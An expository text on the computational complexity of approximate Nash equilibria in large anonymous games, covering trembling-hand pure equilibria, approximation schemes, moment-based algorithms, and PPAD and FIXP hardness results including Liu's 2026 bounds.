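Peretz and colleagues use the party where some guests like an even attendance and others an odd one to show that fixed actions are not always enough for an approximate equilibrium. Suppose each person gets 1 if the attendance is the kind she likes and 0 otherwise, whether or not she goes. Once everyone has chosen a fixed action, the attendance is either even or odd, and anyone who wanted the opposite can gain 1 by switching her action. Every pure profile therefore has a gap of 1, the largest possible, however many people there are.

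Mixed equilibria are easy to find in this game. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin to decide whether to go, while the others do whatever they like. Whatever any one person does, someone else is still tossing a coin, so the attendance is even with probability ½ and nobody can gain by changing her strategy.

Trembles have the same effect, and nobody has to choose who tosses the coins. Suppose that, with probability τ, a fair coin toss replaces each person's intended action. If at least one other person trembles, odd and even attendance are equally likely. Going instead of staying at home can therefore change a person's expected payoff by only (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that none of the others trembles. With τ = 0.02, this is 0.13 among 101 people and less than 0.000000002 among 1,001. In the larger group, every profile of fixed intentions with trembles is almost exactly an equilibrium.

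### Fixed actions with trembles

Peretz and colleagues prove that trembles make simple equilibria possible in every large anonymous game, even if its payoffs jump.

1. Replace each payoff by its expected value when everybody trembles with probability τ. The result is again an anonymous game. Its influence λ is small because the other players' trembles blur the effect of any one player. With three or more actions, λ is at most about √(k/(πnτ)).
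2. By Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem, this new game has a pure equilibrium with a gap of at most 2kλ.
3. Let the players intend the same actions in the original game and tremble with probability τ. A player can now also deviate by not trembling. Let b be her best action. If she intends b and trembles, she still gets the payoff of b with probability at least 1 − τ, so the trembling costs her at most τ. Intending b is at most 2kλ better than what she is doing now. The gap is therefore at most

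τ + 2kλ.

More trembling raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest at τ = k/(πn)^(1/3), where the second term is twice the first. The gap is then about

3k / (πn)^(1/3).

For three actions and a million players, τ is 0.02 and the gap is 0.061. With two actions, the influence is somewhat smaller, and the best choice for 10,000 players is τ = 0.05, with a gap of about 0.15. Halving the gap takes eight times as many players, so a gap of 0.01 with three actions requires about 230 million players.

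These figures are for the worst possible game, and many games have better ones. In the contribution game, nobody contributing is an equilibrium even without trembles. If the neighbours tremble anyway, each contributes by accident with probability τ/2, which lowers her expected payoff by only 0.1τ.

One can find such an equilibrium by searching through the counts. With two actions, the search tries every m from 0 to n, where m players intend action 1 and the rest intend action 2. For each m, an action is acceptable to a player if it is close enough to her best reply. A suitable assignment exists if every player has at least one acceptable action, at most m players accept only action 1, and at least m players accept action 1. With more actions, a standard matching algorithm decides whether an assignment exists for each division of the players among the k actions, and the number of divisions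 to try is at most of order nᵏ⁻¹.

Cheng and colleagues had already proved that trembling the actions gives a gap of order n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors and with a larger dependence on k. For a fixed number of actions, their algorithm takes roughly n times as long as reading the payoff tables. They argue that people prefer strategies that are easy to learn and carry out, even at a small loss.

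### Any fixed gap in polynomial time

A gap of order n^(−1/3) is of little use for a group of a few hundred players. In *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games*, Daskalakis (2008) observes that a player has no reason to keep a strategy if she can gain a lot by switching, but may not switch if the gain is too small to justify it. We therefore want to make the gap as small as needed for a given population, which requires more general mixed strategies.

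Finding an equilibrium is difficult because there are infinitely many mixed profiles to check, although checking any one of them is easy. With a thousand players and two actions, a player's opponents can choose in 2⁹⁹⁹ ways, but a computer can add the opponents one at a time and update the probability of each possible count, which takes about half a million updates.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2007), in *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, solved this problem for two actions by allowing only probabilities that are multiples of 1/z, for a whole number z. They proved that one can round any list of probabilities in this way while changing the distribution of the count by a total variation distance of order at most 1/√z, however many players there are. The expected payoff of each action therefore changes by at most this distance, even if the payoff table jumps. The rounding never makes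 a player use an action she did not use before. Rounding an exact equilibrium therefore gives an approximate equilibrium with a gap of order 1/√z.

Rounding each player's probability to the nearest multiple of 1/z does not work. Suppose each of a million people goes to a party with probability one in a million, so the expected attendance is 1. If z = 20, every probability rounds to 0 and nobody goes. Before the rounding, at least one person went with probability 63%, so the total variation distance between the attendance distributions is 0.63. It is better to have 20 people go with probability 1/20 each and keep everyone else at home. The expected attendance is still 1, and the distance from the original distribution is only 0.014.

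There are now z + 1 possible mixed strategies. The algorithm treats each one as a separate action and, as before, tries every way to divide the players among them. For a fixed gap η, the running time is at most a fixed power of n, so the algorithm runs in *polynomial time*. A method that does this for every fixed η is called a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*. But the power is of order 1/η². With z = 100 and a thousand players, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ divisions to try.

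Daskalakis made the search in two-action games much shorter by showing that there is always an approximate equilibrium in which either only on the order of 1/η³ players randomise, or all who randomise use the same probability.

This is because the count is nearly normally distributed when many players randomise, so only its mean and variance matter. Suppose 600 players are indifferent between two actions, and 300 of them choose action 1 with probability 0.3 and the other 300 with probability 0.7. The count has mean 300 and variance 126, the same as if 504 players tossed fair coins, 48 always chose action 1 and 48 never did. The distance between the two distributions is about 0.0001, so expected payoffs barely change.

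In this case the algorithm needs to try only the number of players who randomise, their common probability and the number who always choose action 1. In the other case, it has to round the probabilities of only a few players. The total running time is a power of n that does not depend on η, multiplied by (1/η)^(O(1/η²)).

In 2008 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou extended the approximation scheme to any fixed number of actions. With more than two actions the problem is harder, because the number of players choosing one action no longer determines how many choose each of the others. Their rounding error again does not depend on n. However, the exponent of n in the running time contains a factor of (1/η)^(6k) for k actions, which is 10¹⁸ when k = 3 and η = 0.1. They say the algorithm is not practical.

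The number of actions must stay fixed as the population grows. Otherwise, as Daskalakis and Papadimitriou pointed out in 2007, anonymity makes no difference, because one can rewrite any game as an anonymous one. In the new game, each player chooses a name together with an action and is penalised if the name is not her own. The number of players choosing each combination then shows who did what. With a thousand players and two original actions, the new game has 2,000 actions.

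Payoff tables must also differ between players for the problem to be hard. Chen and colleagues note that if all players have the same table and the number of actions is fixed, an exact equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time.

### Gaps that shrink with the population

The early algorithms check a list of profiles that can be drawn up before seeing the payoffs. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou later proved that any such algorithm needs time exponential in 1/η. For two actions, they also found a faster algorithm that uses the payoffs to guide the search. It relies on *moments*: the sum of the players' probabilities, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on. Suppose two lists of probabilities have the same first few moments, computed separately for probabilities above and below ½. Then the number of players choosing a given action has nearly the same distribution under both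 lists. The number of moments that must match to bring the two distributions within η of each other grows only like log(1/η). By 2016 other researchers had extended this approach to any fixed number of actions.

Goldberg and Turchetta (2014), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, asked how small a gap an algorithm can reach in polynomial time if the gap may depend on n. For games with two actions, their randomised algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with a gap of order n^(−1/4), in which every player uses one of two trembled actions. It queries payoffs at particular counts instead of reading the full payoff tables.

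Cheng and colleagues showed in 2016 that, for any fixed number of actions and any fixed α above 0, one can find an approximate equilibrium with a gap of n^(−1+α) in polynomial time. Their argument for two actions is as follows.

1. Consider the game in which every player must use each action with probability at least η. It has an exact mixed equilibrium. In the original game, being free to ignore this restriction is worth at most η to a player, so the gap is at most η. The term 2kλ does not appear, because the players may choose any mixtures that meet the restriction.
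2. In this equilibrium, the variance of the count is at least nη(1 − η). If η = n^(−1+α), this is about n^α, which grows with the population.
3. When the variance is this large, a fixed number of moments, which depends on α but not on n, determines the distribution accurately enough. The list of combinations of moments to try is then only polynomially long.

A smaller α requires more moments, and the running time grows exponentially in 1/α. At η = 1/n, step 2 guarantees a variance of only about 1, and a fixed number of moments is no longer known to be enough.

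Cheng and colleagues also proved that if an algorithm could reach a gap of n^(−c) in polynomial time for some fixed c even slightly above 1, then another algorithm could reach any gap η in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/η. Computer scientists call the second algorithm a *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme*.

Adding dummy players to a game shows why 1/n is the dividing line. Each dummy gets 1 for one particular action and 0 for any other. Suppose that adding dummies brings the game to N players, and that an algorithm finds an equilibrium of this larger game with a gap of N^(−c). Each dummy then takes a wrong action with probability at most N^(−c), so the probability that at least one dummy does so is at most N^(1−c). If c is above 1, this probability is tiny when N is large, so the original players face almost exactly their original game. N needs to be no larger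 than a fixed power of 1/η or the original number of players. If c is below 1, the expected number of dummies who take a wrong action may grow with N, and the argument fails.

### A gap of 1/n

The moment-based algorithms also work at a gap of 1/n, but they need *quasipolynomial* time, in which the exponent of n grows like a power of log n. For a thousand players, n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, compared with a billion for n³ and about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

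To show that polynomial time is not enough, researchers rely on an unproved assumption about a problem called *End-of-Line*. In this problem, two short programs describe a network with 2ʳ points. One program computes the next point on a given point's path and the other computes the previous one, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist because the path from the given point must end, but following it may take nearly 2ʳ steps.

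PPAD is the class of search problems that can be translated into End-of-Line in polynomial time. A problem in this class is *PPAD-complete* if End-of-Line can also be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Finding an approximate equilibrium with a sufficiently small gap is PPAD-complete for general games, even those with two players.

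The *exponential time hypothesis for PPAD* holds that solving End-of-Line takes time exponential in the length M of its description, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is stronger than the claim that End-of-Line has no polynomial-time algorithm. Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, under this hypothesis, finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game requires quasipolynomial time even for some fixed gap.

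Researchers still use the hypothesis to study two-player games. In a game with N actions per player, exhaustive search finds an equilibrium with gap η in about N^((log N)/η²) time. Under this hypothesis and a further conjecture about PPAD, *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) shows that the exponent cannot be much smaller. In anonymous games with few actions, by contrast, an equilibrium with any fixed gap can be found in polynomial time.

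In October 2026 Liu published hardness results for anonymous games with two and three actions. A later version of the paper shows that, under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, every deterministic algorithm that finds an equilibrium with a gap of 1/n in three-action games needs time of about n^(log n), where the exponent is accurate up to lower-order factors. This holds even if every payoff is a multiple of 1/(4n). Together with the algorithm of Cheng and colleagues, this bound implies that, under the same hypothesis, a gap of n^(−a) with three actions takes polynomial time if a is between 0 and 1, and more than polynomial time if a is 1 or larger. It also rules out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme.

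An ordinary proof of PPAD-completeness would not have worked at this gap, because the quasipolynomial algorithms would then solve all of PPAD in quasipolynomial time, which contradicts the hypothesis. Liu instead translates End-of-Line into games that are much larger than the original problem, but not so large that the lower bound becomes trivial.

The hard games have payoffs that jump. When payoffs are smooth, searching through the counts finds a pure approximate equilibrium with a gap of order 1/n in polynomial time. The same holds for games whose payoffs depend on a noisy public histogram with an error of fixed size, because the noise makes the expected payoffs smooth. The hardness result is therefore no obstacle to near-equilibrium play in the repeated games of Pai and colleagues.

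### Reading individual probabilities from counts

In most hardness proofs, one player's mixed strategy stores a number and other players respond to it. Liu shows how this is possible in an anonymous game, even though each player sees only how many others chose each action. The demonstration uses the two opponents from the earlier example of total variation distance, who choose action A independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The first and last rows of the table are Liu's.

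| p₁ and p₂ | Average number on A | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a player gets 1 when both opponents choose A and 0 otherwise, the expected payoff is p₁p₂, which differs between the rows. The sum and product of two probabilities determine both of them. For example, if the sum is 1 and the product is 0.24, the probabilities must be 0.6 and 0.4. With more opponents, the distribution of the number who choose A likewise determines all their probabilities.

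The distribution stays the same if two opponents swap strategies, so it does not show which opponent has which probability. The proofs therefore give each player a different reference probability as a label.

Chen and colleagues did this in 2014 with probabilities on very different scales. Player i plays one of two special actions with total probability about rⁱ, where r is tiny, and the split between the two actions encodes her number. The players' incentives keep these totals in place, and the other players' payoff tables recover the numbers from the distribution of counts. This lets an anonymous game simulate a *polymatrix game*, in which each player's payoff is the sum of her payoffs from separate games with named opponents.

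This method works only for extremely small gaps. If r is 0.001, the third player uses her two special actions only once in a billion rounds. A player's possible gain from dropping an action is its probability times the loss from using it, so unless the gap is below a billionth, she can split that probability between the two actions in any way. Chen and colleagues therefore proved PPAD-completeness for a gap of 2^(−nᶜ), for any fixed c above 0, with seven actions. Cheng and colleagues noticed that five are enough.

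At a gap of 1/n, the labels cannot be so small. In Liu's proof, the reference probabilities lie close together, and each player stores her number as a small displacement from her reference. To read one player's number, a payoff table must respond to her displacement but not, to first order, to anyone else's. Liu builds such tables from polynomials in the counts. If the references of m players lie on a line, the polynomial's degree must grow in proportion to m. With three actions, each player has two free probabilities, so the references can lie on a square grid, and the degree grows like √m. To pick out one of 100 players, for example, the polynomial only has to distinguish ten rows and ten columns.

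The degree matters because high-degree polynomials have very large coefficients. Scaling the table to fit between 0 and 1 therefore makes the payoff differences that encode the information tiny. Players respond to these differences only if they are large enough compared with 1/n, so n has to be very large. On the grid, log n is about √m, up to logarithmic factors. An End-of-Line problem of length M needs about M stored numbers, so M is about (log n)², and a time of 2ᴹ is about n^(log n).

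On a line, log n would be about m and 2ᴹ would be at most roughly a power of n, so this method would not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

Another difficulty is that the tables measure a displacement x with an error that grows like x², and nothing obvious stops the players in an approximate equilibrium from choosing large displacements. Liu therefore makes each player solve an equation that sets x³ equal to a constant plus a weighted sum of the other players' numbers. If the largest number were 2 or more, its cube would outweigh the sum and the error, and the equation could not hold. All the numbers therefore stay below 2, where the errors are small enough.

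### Two actions and exact equilibria

With two actions, each player has only one free probability, which cannot serve as both a label and a stored number. Liu therefore stores each number x in a pair of players. Their odds of choosing action 1 are x and v times a common, very small scale, where v is close to 1 − x. The product of the two odds then contains x(1 − x), which Liu extracts from the counts through other players' payoffs. By encoding a system of quadratic equations this way, Liu proves that finding an equilibrium of a two-action game with a gap of 2^(−nᶜ) is PPAD-complete for any fixed rational c above 0.

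The result holds even for very simple payoff tables. One action always has a payoff of ½, and for all but at most two players, the other action's payoff is constant except at five or fewer counts. But the gap is extremely small, about 10⁻³⁰ for 10,000 players and c = ½. It is still unknown whether finding an approximate equilibrium with a gap of 1/n in two-action games takes more than polynomial time.

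Exact equilibria are harder still to find, partly because they may involve irrational probabilities, which a computer cannot write out in full. Goldberg and Turchetta found an anonymous game with three players and two actions that has no equilibrium with only rational probabilities. Liu proved that finding an exact equilibrium with three actions is complete for FIXP, the class of problems of finding exact fixed points of functions built from addition, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum. Finding an exact equilibrium is also FIXP-complete in general games with three or more players, so anonymity does not make the exact problem easier.

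Because exact solutions allow no error, the proof can use labels that lie close together. Each player's label is the total probability, near ⅔, that she is prescribed to put on two of her three actions. Most players have different labels, and the way a player splits her total between the two actions stores a number. At an exact equilibrium, the players' incentives force each total to equal its prescribed value.

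A profile with a small gap can still be far from every exact equilibrium, and Liu also considers the problem of finding one within a given distance of an exact equilibrium. With three actions, this problem is complete for FIXPₐ, the version of FIXP for approximate solutions of this kind.
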